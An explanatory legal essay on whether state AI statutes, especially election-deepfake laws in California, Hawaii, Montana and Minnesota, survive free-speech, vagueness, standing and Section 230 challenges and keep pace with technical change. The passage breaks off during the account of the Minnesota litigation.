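# How well technology-specific AI statutes survive court challenges and technical change

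## Technology-specific laws, technology-neutral laws and what counts as survival

A technology-specific statute defines what it covers by a named technology, technique or technical measurement. Examples include laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and laws on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A technology-neutral rule applies to conduct or harm whatever means a person uses. Defamation law, for example, gives people a remedy for false statements that damage their reputation, whether the statement appeared in a newspaper or a synthetic video. American states have passed many AI-specific statutes since 2024, and opponents have challenged several of them in court. How long those statutes last depends on court rulings and on technical change, which can happen much faster than a legislature can amend a definition.

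The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), or AB 2839, was in force for about two weeks before a federal judge barred the state from enforcing almost all of it. The law prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive fake media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment in the months around an election. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 17, 2024, and it took effect immediately because the presidential election was seven weeks away. Christopher Kohls, who posts AI-made parodies of politicians under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued the same day. On October 2, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

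*California's new law against election deepfakes blocked by judge over free speech worries* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that Newsom's spokesman expected the courts to uphold the state's power to regulate deepfakes, while Kohls's lawyer said that new technologies do not change free-speech principles. David Loy of the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, had already argued for the technology-neutral alternative of defamation law, which has settled standards for proving that a fake is defamatory.

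### One rule written four ways

"Specific" and "neutral" are the ends of a scale. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, illustrate it with a park. A town could forbid people to use an AK-47 there, or a gun, or a weapon, or it could forbid any activity that might hurt others. The wording gets more durable along the way and also less clear. A rule against faked videos of political candidates can climb the same scale:

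1. *By technique.* No one may publish a false video of a candidate made with a generative adversarial network.
2. *By AI.* No one may publish an AI-generated video that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something.
3. *By digital alteration.* No one may publish a digitally altered video that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something.
4. *By harm.* No one may knowingly deceive people about a candidate's words or acts, by any means, and so obtain their money or keep them from voting.

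A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks, one of which produces fakes while the other learns to spot them. It was the usual way to make a deepfake in the late 2010s. Most video generators now use diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, so a rule limited to the older technique would miss most of the fakes people make today. The Washington State Legislature's *Action by candidate for relief and damages* names the older technique but adds "or other digital technology", so the statute covers digital alteration generally, with the older technique as an example.

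A statute that uses the term "AI-generated" solves the diffusion problem but leaves two others. It doesn't cover an editor who splices real footage by hand, although viewers may be just as badly misled. Someone must also decide how much AI editing makes a video AI-generated, now that ordinary cameras and sound tools contain AI.

AB 2839 covered media that someone had "intentionally digitally created or modified" so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. This wording includes people who edit existing recordings. But almost every recording today is digital and almost every published one has been adjusted in some way, so the drafters had to exclude minor changes, such as those to brightness, contrast and background noise. Broader wording requires exceptions of this kind, and each one creates another boundary that people can dispute.

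Federal law already has something close to the harm version. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as spokesmen for a rival on a matter that damages the rival, and it bars anyone from posing as a campaign's representative to raise money. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission to clarify that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The agency received more than 2,000 comments and decided against a new regulation. It instead issued guidance, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which appeared nine days after Newsom signed AB 2839. The guidance reads the statute as "technology neutral", so it applies equally to fraud committed with a forged signature, an AI-made recording or a tool not yet invented.

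A technology-neutral law can still be narrow. The federal ban does not cover a private person who, in his own name, posts a fake video of a candidate and asks nobody for money, as many parodists do.

A technology-neutral law can be precise. Crootof and Ard give the example of an ordinance against noise above 50 decibels at night, which is technology-neutral and exact, and contrast it with a town's rule that people with leaf blowers "exercise courtesy", which is technology-specific and very loose. The decibel limit is based on the nuisance itself, whereas laws with training-computation thresholds use the number of computer operations as a proxy for a danger that lawmakers cannot measure directly.

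A legislature also keeps most of the power to decide hard cases when it uses technology-specific wording. When the wording is neutral, judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies decide them one at a time, by applying old words to new facts.

Making a law as general as possible does not solve the problem. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, uses car brakes to explain why in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). A law could require a particular anti-lock system, or it could set a stopping distance on a wet road and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. The stopping distance is fair to every kind of brake on the market, but unfair to a future car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Bennett Moses argues that only a rule as general as the lawmakers' highest goal would treat every future invention fairly. That rule would read "All must act so as to preserve human life",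 and no car maker would design a safer car because of it. Scholars still disagree about how general drafters should make laws.

### Validity and fit

A statute's survival depends on its validity and its fit. It is valid if the courts let it operate, and it fits if it still covers the conduct that lawmakers wrote it for, and only that conduct.

A law can come to fit its purpose less well even if its text stays the same. Bennett Moses illustrates this with the classroom example of a rule against vehicles in the park. If somebody invented a silent, harmless bubble car, the rule would forbid it for no reason. If somebody invented a noisy hover car that flies above the park, the rule might not cover it. A drafter may accept some mismatch at the start for the sake of clarity, and new technology can later make it worse even if the drafter did nothing wrong.

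Four kinds of failure stop a law from operating, in whole or in part:

- *Struck down.* A court holds the law invalid and forbids its enforcement for good. AB 2839 ended this way in August 2025, when, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that it violated free-speech rights and was too vague.
- *Blocked for some parties.* The law stays on the books, but the state may not enforce it against those who won the case. Newsom signed a companion law, AB 2655, which told large platforms to block deceptive election content. The judgment quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* bars enforcement against two named companies, X Corp. and the video platform Rumble.
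- *Preempted.* Federal law displaces the state law. This was the ground of decision in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California: the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability over what their users post.
- *Repealed before it applies.* The legislature withdraws or replaces the law before anyone has had to comply. No court need rule on it, though the prospect of a lawsuit may be part of the reason.

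Three more leave the law in force and off target:

- *Evaded.* People change their method to get outside the definition and go on doing the harm. A campaign that may not publish AI-generated video hires an impersonator and a good make-up artist.
- *Obsolete.* The conduct moves elsewhere, or the reason for the rule disappears, without anyone trying to escape it. A California rule of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Bennett Moses points out that blood tests made the distinction arbitrary, and the state changed the rule in 1980.
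- *Stretched to conduct nobody intended.* Section 230 is an example. Courts read it as a protection for free speech online, and Crootof and Ard note that Airbnb has invoked it against restrictions on short-term property rentals.

A law can remain valid after technical change has stopped it from serving most of its purpose. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be compensated for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Copying later moved to the internet. According to Bennett Moses, there is no real reason to repeal the act, which is still valid but doesn't cover most of the copying it was meant to address.

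AB 2839 failed for the opposite reason. Its definition covered any digital method, including ones that nobody had invented in 2024, so new software would probably not have made it outdated. But its definition of harm was too loose. Content only had to be "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's "electoral prospects", and Mendez thought that almost any altered content could meet that description in somebody's eyes. Fraud law also covers any means, but it is strict about injury. A drafter who broadens the means a law covers without narrowing the harm runs the same risk as AB 2839.

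### How a constitutional challenge proceeds

To challenge a law in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which means a real injury from the law or a credible threat of one. Kohls established standing easily, and California did not dispute it. In July 2024 he had posted a parody advertisement with altered audio of Kamala Harris, and a repost by Elon Musk drew more than 100 million views. Newsom responded publicly that manipulating a voice in that way should be illegal.

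A full case can take years, so challengers usually begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the court decides the case. They must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. In a speech case, showing that they are likely to win nearly settles the other points, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable and hold that preventing a constitutional violation is always in the public interest. A court can therefore block a law in fifteen days. Mendez ruled on the written arguments, without a hearing.

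A challenger can also choose between an as-applied challenge, which claims that a law is invalid as used against one party, and a facial challenge, which claims that it is invalid in general. Facial challenges are harder to win. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, judges hearing a facial free-speech claim must first work out everything the law covers, and may strike it down only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Kohls met that standard, but NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, did not in its challenge to California's limits on addictive social media feeds. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, by EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the result, explains that NetChoice had not shown how each covered company's feed worked or why it was expressive.

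How hard judges press the state depends on what the law regulates:

| Level of review | Where it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic regulation | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Many rules that burden speech without targeting its content | An important interest, and no much greater burden on speech than it needs |
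| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its topic, message or truth | A compelling interest, served by the least restrictive means |

Laws that require someone to publish or report information do not fit neatly into one category. Courts may treat the duty as forced speech and apply strict scrutiny, or apply a lighter test to factual statements in a commercial setting. One AI-specific law of this kind, a California statute, makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. It survived its first test when a federal district court refused to block it after Elon Musk's company xAI sued. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended the ruling on appeal by relying on "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

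The level of review also determines whether a law's poor fit threatens its validity. A court applying rational basis review will not strike down a law merely because it covers somewhat too much or too little. But the same mismatch can invalidate a law under strict scrutiny, since a law that restricts harmless speech is not the least restrictive means of preventing harm.

A challenger can also argue that a law is too vague for people to tell from its text what it forbids. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept two parts of a California children's privacy law blocked because they did not clearly describe the prohibited conduct. Those parts covered the use of data and manipulative design, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Affirms Injunction In Part In Children’s Online Privacy Act Challenge* (2026). Preemption is a separate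 argument that needs no finding about speech. Mendez ruled against AB 2655 under Section 230 without deciding the free-speech claims.

A successful challenge may strike down only part of a law. Judges can sever an invalid part and leave the rest in force if it makes sense alone. In October 2024 Mendez left in force AB 2839's requirement for a spoken label on audio-only fakes, but it was struck down with the rest of the law the next year. Orders also differ in whom they protect. The satirical site The Babylon Bee had brought its own suit against AB 2839, and the *Order on Injunction* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, confirmed that the existing injunction covered the site "by that order's plain language". The AB 2655 judgment for X Corp. and Rumble named only those two companies.

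Either side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for a final judgment. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the challengers asked the Ninth Circuit to keep the block in place. These appeals can take years, as the law firm Cooley's account of the children's privacy case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), shows. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a district judge blocked all of it in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order in August 2024. The district court then issued a second injunction, which the Ninth Circuit narrowed in March 2026, allowing several of the duties to take effect. The case was still in the district court without a final judgment two and a half years after the first injunction.

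## How free-speech review struck down election-deepfake laws

The October 2024 order against AB 2839 rested on a prediction that the challengers would win. On August 29, 2025, Judge Mendez ruled for them again, this time with a permanent injunction. By then The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined Kohls. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no fact that matters is in dispute. Mendez gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

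The judge followed the usual order of free-speech review. He asked whether the law singled out speech because of its content, whether that speech fell into a category the First Amendment leaves unprotected, and, if it was protected, whether California could still justify the restriction. Kohls's July 2024 parody is a good test of each step. The Washington Times (2024) described its altered audio as making Kamala Harris seem to say inane and politically damaging things.

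### Topic, viewpoint and speaker

AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). It covered fake media about candidates, elected officials, election officials, ballots and voting equipment, but not, for example, a fake celebrity advertisement. Judge Mendez held that the law was content-based because whether a video broke it depended on the video's subject and on whether the events shown had happened. California conceded that strict scrutiny was the right test.

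He also found that the law discriminated based on viewpoint. It covered a fake about a candidate only if the fake was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or prospects, and a fake about the voting process only if it was likely to undermine confidence in the result. If Kohls had used the same software to make a flattering fake of Harris, AB 2839 would not have applied. Courts treat viewpoint discrimination as the most serious kind of content-based rule because it lets the government favor one side of an argument.

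The law also treated speakers differently. A candidate could post altered media of herself if she labeled it, so Harris's campaign could have published a doctored video of Harris with a label. A broadcaster could air a deceptive video with a disclaimer, and neither broadcasters nor websites had to pay damages. Kohls could rely only on the exception for satire, which required a label, and he challenged that requirement too.

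These findings helped the challengers with the hardest part of a facial challenge. California argued, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, that the law should stand if its valid applications outweighed its invalid ones. Mendez answered that a law whose text discriminates does so in every application, so a court has nothing to weigh. Kohls could therefore win based on the statute's text, unlike NetChoice in the addictive-feeds case.

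### Why the law went beyond defamation and fraud

California argued that AB 2839 resembled restrictions on defamation and fraud, which are among the few long-standing exceptions to First Amendment protection. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, and a plurality of the justices refused to treat false statements as a general category of unprotected speech. Mendez read the decision as protecting even a deliberate lie unless something else is present, usually a specific harm to somebody or a material gain for the liar.

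Fraud law requires a victim who relied on the lie or suffered an actual injury. AB 2839 required neither, only that the content meet a loose standard of likely electoral harm. Nobody had to show that a single viewer believed Harris had spoken the words in Kohls's video, let alone changed a vote because of it. EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the state, suggested comparing AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

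Mendez thought the most important difference was who could sue. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation suffered, but AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue for damages and attorney's fees, even from someone who had only republished it. Given how many people saw the Harris video, a law like this would have given a vast number of strangers a possible claim against Kohls and people who shared his work. Mendez wrote that the law let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar", and he saw a real risk of malicious lawsuits.

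### Existing remedies as less restrictive alternatives

Mendez then agreed with California that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The legislature had pointed to the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and told people not to vote. The state's expert cited research suggesting that deepfakes can influence votes, keep people away from the polls and weaken trust in results.

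The law failed because Mendez found that California could address election deepfakes by less restrictive means. He relied on *IMDb.com v. Becerra*, a 2020 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that a state may not restrict speech if it can solve the problem with laws that don't. He wrote that California already had defamation law, privacy torts and copyright, which people can use if altered depictions harm their reputations.

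At this point the technology-neutral rules counted directly against the technology-specific statute. A legislature that passes an AI law usually believes that general law misses the new problem or deals with it too late. In most areas of regulation it can act on that belief without proving it, but under strict scrutiny the state must prove it with evidence that the other remedies would fail. The Ninth Circuit held in *IMDb.com* that a lack of such proof is enough to defeat a law. A specific law is therefore harder to defend when general law appears, on paper, to handle the problem well.

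A later case over Hawaii's Act 191, a similar law, shows how hard it is for a state to escape this argument. To show that the act mostly restricted unprotected speech, Hawaii conceded that much of what it covered was already defamation. The judge took this concession as a reason to think that defamation law could be enough (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But if Hawaii had said that the act went far beyond defamation, it would have admitted to restricting protected speech. A state can avoid both problems only by identifying unprotected speech that existing law doesn't deal with adequately.

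The reasoning is weak because an existing remedy may still work badly. Neither judge examined how often candidates win defamation cases over deepfakes or how long those cases take. They didn't have to, because the states had the burden of proof.

Mendez also described narrower laws that might have survived:

- A law limited to false speech that actually interferes with voting, or coerces or intimidates voters.
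- A law limited to factual statements that are demonstrably false, such as the wrong time, date, place or manner of voting.
- A law that lets only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech actually harmed them.

For the second suggestion, he cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks states have more room to punish lies about election procedures than lies about candidates. The first suggestion would probably cover the Biden robocalls, which were California's best example of the danger. None of the three suggestions would cover the Harris video unless it prevented someone from voting, or Harris could show that the video was unprotected speech and had harmed her. A legislature could write any of the three into law with or without mentioning AI.

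### Labels, vagueness and the parts that might have been saved

California argued that the law did not threaten Kohls, because it covered only content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, and nobody would take a parody for one. But Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' work for authentic content. The state had also undercut its own argument by writing, at the preliminary stage, that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded that it was real.

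AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a notice that the media had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". California compared this notice to the disclosures required of campaign donors, which courts review under a more lenient test. Mendez held that any duty to add a message to non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, even when the message is true, and wrote that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke". The prescribed size was a further problem, because in many videos the notice would have filled the whole screen. The Ninth Circuit had earlier rejected a health warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement.

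This ruling did not cover California's separate law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads. The Los Angeles Times (2024) counted that law among the rules that remained on the books after Mendez's first order.

The law was also too vague. Mendez imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might please her supporters and offend other voters, so whether it harms her prospects depends on who is watching. A speaker can't know that in advance, and an official or a hostile viewer can decide it however they like. The Harris video was a better example. WORLD's *California ruling protects deepfake satire* recounts that Newsom responded to it by promising to sign a bill "in a matter of weeks" to make such manipulation illegal. A year later, in court, the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether AB 2839 covered that video.

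California then asked Mendez to keep whatever parts of the overbroad law he could. He rejected both the spoken label for audio-only fakes, which he had left in force in 2024, and the satire label without its font-size rule. With the invalid parts removed, the law would have covered too little speech to serve the state's purpose. The audio rule came from a section on candidates who portray themselves, so on its own it would have applied only to that group. The satire label on its own would have required notices on satire but not on fakes made to deceive.

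The judge held AB 2839 invalid on its face, but his injunction protects only "the named Plaintiffs" from enforcement. Anyone else the state pursued under the law would have to cite his ruling in arguing their case to another judge.

### Hawaii and Montana

Judge Shanlyn Park wrote the Hawaii ruling, *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The decision came on January 30, 2026, three days before Act 191's restrictions, which apply from February of each election year, were due to resume. The Babylon Bee had sued with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics and religion.

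Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Unlike AB 2839, it did not obviously favor one side, because it covered advertisements both for and against a candidate and any change in voting behavior. Park accepted that the text did not discriminate by viewpoint, but she expected that enforcement would, because candidates would not sue over fakes that won them votes.

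This improvement made little difference to the result. The act still regulated speech by topic and treated broadcasters and internet services more leniently than individuals, which was enough for strict scrutiny. Because the text did not discriminate by viewpoint, Park was less sure that she could skip the comparison of the act's valid and invalid applications under *Moody*, so she carried it out as a precaution. The state's lawyer conceded that the act covered a private message seen by only one person. Park concluded that the unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones.

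O'Brien's plans illustrate the problem with rules based on electoral harm. She wanted to post an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green. An endorsement appears to support Green, but she hoped the post would persuade people to vote against him. Under Act 191, she would have had to estimate the risk of each effect, and a wrong guess could have led to a criminal charge.

Montana's Senate Bill 25 of 2025 covers AI-generated or synthetic content that falsely depicts a candidate or party, if the maker intended to injure a reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026), written by the challengers' lawyers, describes the statute as harsher than the laws of California and Hawaii. On the lawyers' reading, the sponsor of a message can violate the statute through negligence, without proof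 that the content caused harm or was likely to.

Their client was Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator who runs the political committee Accountability in State Government. His mailers used AI images to attack legislators' votes. Two showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, and a third showed a candidate holding a gas pump that poured out money, with the price listed as an "Arm" and a "Leg". The targets and their allies filed complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

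Senate Bill 25 expressly exempts satire but doesn't define it. On the day of the August 2026 court hearing, the challengers' legal group, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, announced in a press release, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, that the commissioner had accepted that the exemption applied and had promised to dismiss the complaints. An undefined exemption may eventually clear a satirist, but it doesn't prevent an opponent from starting a case. By the time of the hearing, Bartel had already faced complaints during a primary campaign.

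On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law remains enforceable against everyone else. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the earlier complaints and the commissioner's own actions persuaded Watters that the challengers' fear of enforcement was legitimate. The challengers had argued that the law discriminates by viewpoint because it permits a flattering deepfake and forbids a hostile one. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media, attributes the injunction to that concern.

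| | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Montana, Senate Bill 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Content "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | A risk of hurting a candidate or changing votes | None, if the maker intended to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
| State of mind of the distributor | Knowledge and malice | Recklessness | "Knew or should have known" |
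| Private claimants | Any recipient | The person depicted, candidates, and groups representing voters | Candidates and parties |
| Penalties | Civil damages | Damages, fines and criminal charges | Damages up to $10,000, civil penalties and criminal charges |
| Satire | Lawful with a label | No exemption, though any labeled media is lawful | Exempt |
| Court order | Permanent, for the named plaintiffs | Permanent, with no limit to the plaintiffs | Preliminary, for Bartel and his committee |

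The three rulings are not fully independent, because all three judges sit in the Ninth Circuit and apply the same appeals-court precedents. Park also quoted Mendez repeatedly, and The Babylon Bee was a plaintiff before both. The rulings are trial-court decisions, which other judges may decline to follow. Courts have not yet tested some comparable laws on free-speech grounds. AB 2655 was struck down under a federal statute instead. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Minnesota's ban stays in force during litigation because a legislator who challenged it waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

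### Whether the technology-specific wording was the cause

Older laws against false campaign speech applied whatever technology the speaker used, and they also fared badly in court, so the references to AI or digital media in all three statutes may not explain why they failed. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota's law on false statements in campaigns. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Ohio's law in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), after the Supreme Court had sent the case back to the lower courts. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit ruled against a North Carolina law on "derogatory reports" about candidates.

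The judges in those cases objected to many of the features that later troubled Mendez and Park. Monforton and Schulman, who cite all three decisions for their side, note that Minnesota relied on common sense, not empirical evidence, to show that false statements change elections. The Eighth Circuit also worried that opponents would time their complaints to distract a campaign, since a complaint does its damage on the day someone files it. The Sixth Circuit saw the same risk in Ohio. North Carolina's law, like AB 2839, covered only speech that attacked a candidate. Mendez cited *Grimmett* when he found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint.

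AB 2839 failed far more because of its loose definition of harm, its one-sided coverage and the wide range of people it allowed to sue than because it referred to a technology. Without the word "digitally", the law would also have covered a staged photograph or a film with an impersonator, so it would have restricted more speech and kept every defect that Mendez found. If California had instead kept the reference to digital media and limited the law to recordings that give a false date for an election, the law would have fit one of the narrower versions that Mendez described. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

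The wording about technology did matter in a smaller way. Hawaii's list of techniques ended with "digital technology", which the act left undefined, and Park accepted that the term could include any change to an image, however minor. The term was too broad, and legislatures make that problem worse when they move toward technology-neutral wording.

A state that singles out a technology also has to explain why it needs a rule for deepfakes but not for false leaflets. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii argued that written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread just as fast. In Montana's legislature, Representative Cochran suggested that an AI fake is no different in kind from a real photograph printed beside an invented story. When a law leaves out these other forms of deception, judges may infer that the state doesn't really need it. A technology-neutral ban avoids this problem,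 but the state must then justify restricting all the other speech it covers.

These statutes were about elections, and what they prohibited depended on whether the depiction was true. Both features weaken a defense that supporters could offer, which is that the laws regulate a method of deception and leave every opinion free. Supporters could argue that a faked recording resembles impersonation more than argument because it puts words in a real person's mouth. A general law against realistic impersonation, with no mention of candidates, would avoid the objection about elections, but it would still have to address the need for a specific harm under *Alvarez*.

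### The argument that corrections come too late

The states' best answer is that political deepfakes spread too quickly for a government to counteract them. Experts for California and Hawaii both made this argument. California's also called the fakes "sticky," and Hawaii's added that they are highly realistic. On this view, the rule that true speech is the remedy for false speech assumes there is time to reply. A fake released two days before a vote leaves almost none, and a defamation judgment would come long after the count.

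The challengers filed evidence that corrections can keep up with deepfakes. In California, their expert cited Community Notes, which X users write and rate to correct one another's posts, and Grok, the chatbot built into X. He called them "scalable solutions" already in use. In Hawaii, another expert cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced both engagement with misinformation and its spread. He also thought that teaching people to recognize fakes would probably work better than a ban. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with stronger media skills are more likely to identify a deepfake, but said that teaching the electorate would take more resources than a ban. Park responded by citing a Supreme Court rule that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

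Park's treatment of counter-speech is easier to criticize. A judge who decides a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh evidence, as she noted at the start of her opinion. The experts disagreed about whether corrections arrive in time, yet she found "despite the competing evidence" that counter-speech appeared to be a viable alternative. Hawaii could argue that this question needed a trial, but it might well lose anyway, because it had offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate, and Park treated that as a separate failure.

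The speed argument is also weaker than it seems. Under AB 2839, a claimant would usually sue after a fake had appeared, when it might already have reached millions of people. The law could prevent that spread only if the fear of being sued kept people from posting fakes, and that fear deters satirists as well as fraudsters. O'Brien said she would not post her images while Act 191 applied. To stop a fake in time, a law has to discourage it before anyone knows whether it will do harm, and Mendez objected to this when he distinguished AB 2839 from defamation and fraud.

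A required label is a message that the state makes a speaker deliver, and both Mendez and Park applied strict scrutiny to it, even though a label requirement is not a ban. Senator Janet Ellis, the main sponsor of Montana's law, made that distinction when she defended the law to the television station KTVQ: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up." A label also travels with the video, so viewers don't have to rely on a later correction reaching them.

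A state that wanted to win with an argument about speed would need evidence from before the law passed, and the legislatures collected little. California had the New Hampshire robocalls as evidence, but Mendez found no substantial evidence that other means of dealing with deceptive content would fail. Hawaii's record did not show whether legislators had looked at any deepfake that affected an election or considered alternatives to the act. In Montana, according to Monforton and Schulman, Ellis told a committee in January 2025 that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana", but that people knew they were coming and wanted to regulate them.

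## Challenges decided by standing, timing and federal preemption

Minnesota's election-deepfake law resembles those that failed in California, Hawaii and Montana, but it is still in force. The legislature passed it as a criminal statute in May 2023. It prohibits spreading a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sender knows or should know that it is fake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. Under a 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate who violates the law also forfeits the nomination or office. Two sets of challengers have raised free-speech objections like those that succeeded elsewhere, but the main rulings in both cases rested on other grounds. The law's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it is well drafted.

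### Who may challenge the Minnesota law

Christopher Kohls, the parodist who defeated AB 2839, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued Minnesota officials in September 2024. Both had posted the same fake video of Kamala Harris. Kohls's copy on YouTube carried the label "PARODY" and a notice about digital editing. Franson shared Elon Musk's X post of the video, and neither she nor Musk labeled it a parody.

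To have standing, people who sue before being prosecuted must show that they intend to do something the Constitution arguably protects and the statute forbids, and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, applied this test in *Kohls v. Ellison* in February 2026. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) held that Kohls lacked standing because his video was labeled as parody. The statute covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and nobody can reasonably take a video labeled as parody for a statement of fact. Franson had standing because her unlabeled copy was arguably a deepfake. Minnesota argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without a label, but its own expert had testified that users often can't tell such videos from real ones.

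Kohls's two other arguments failed for lack of evidence. He said he also posted videos without labels, but he had not shown the trial judge any. He also said the law would deter others from sharing his work and so cost him income, but he could not identify anyone it had deterred, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

In March 2026, Kohls asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute has no exception for accompanying text. Musk's repost supports their argument because it showed how easily a video loses its label. The panel's reading does help Kohls in one way, because an appeals court has now concluded that his labeled parodies are outside the law. But state courts have final authority over what a state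 statute means, and a county prosecutor could still ask them for a broader reading. Minnesota's lawyers were still citing the panel's opinion as authority in August 2026.

AB 2839 had a similar reasonable-person test, and Kohls labeled his video the same way when he challenged that law. But California never disputed his standing, so Judge Mendez went on to the free-speech questions. The two states' litigation choices help explain why Kohls won a ruling on the merits only in California.

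Musk's company X Corp. sued separately in April 2025. It claimed that the law violated the federal and state constitutions, was too vague, and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that defeated AB 2655 (Hals, 2025, *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns*). Judge Laura Provinzino, who had also ruled on Kohls's case, put the constitutional claims on hold during the Kohls appeal and let the Section 230 claim go ahead (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*).

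On December 2, 2025, Judge Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim against Minnesota's deepfake law. The statute requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had never said that it spreads deepfakes for that purpose. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted this in court. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025) quotes her finding that X was "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes and left most of the work of correcting them to other users. X also argued that its terms of service could count as an agreement to spread deepfakes, which the statute separately forbids, but Provinzino found that nothing in the terms had such a purpose. She did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

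These rulings reflect only the part of the statute's wording that determines whom it covers. An intent requirement leaves most platforms outside the law, which protects them from prosecution but also means fewer well-funded parties can challenge it. The requirement doesn't settle whether Minnesota may punish the people the law still covers, such as a legislator who shares a joke without a label.

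### When a challenger waits too long

Franson had standing, but Judge Provinzino denied her a preliminary injunction. Franson had asked for it on October 11, 2024, more than sixteen months after the legislature passed the law, which she had voted for. Provinzino held that someone facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and the Eighth Circuit found no abuse of discretion.

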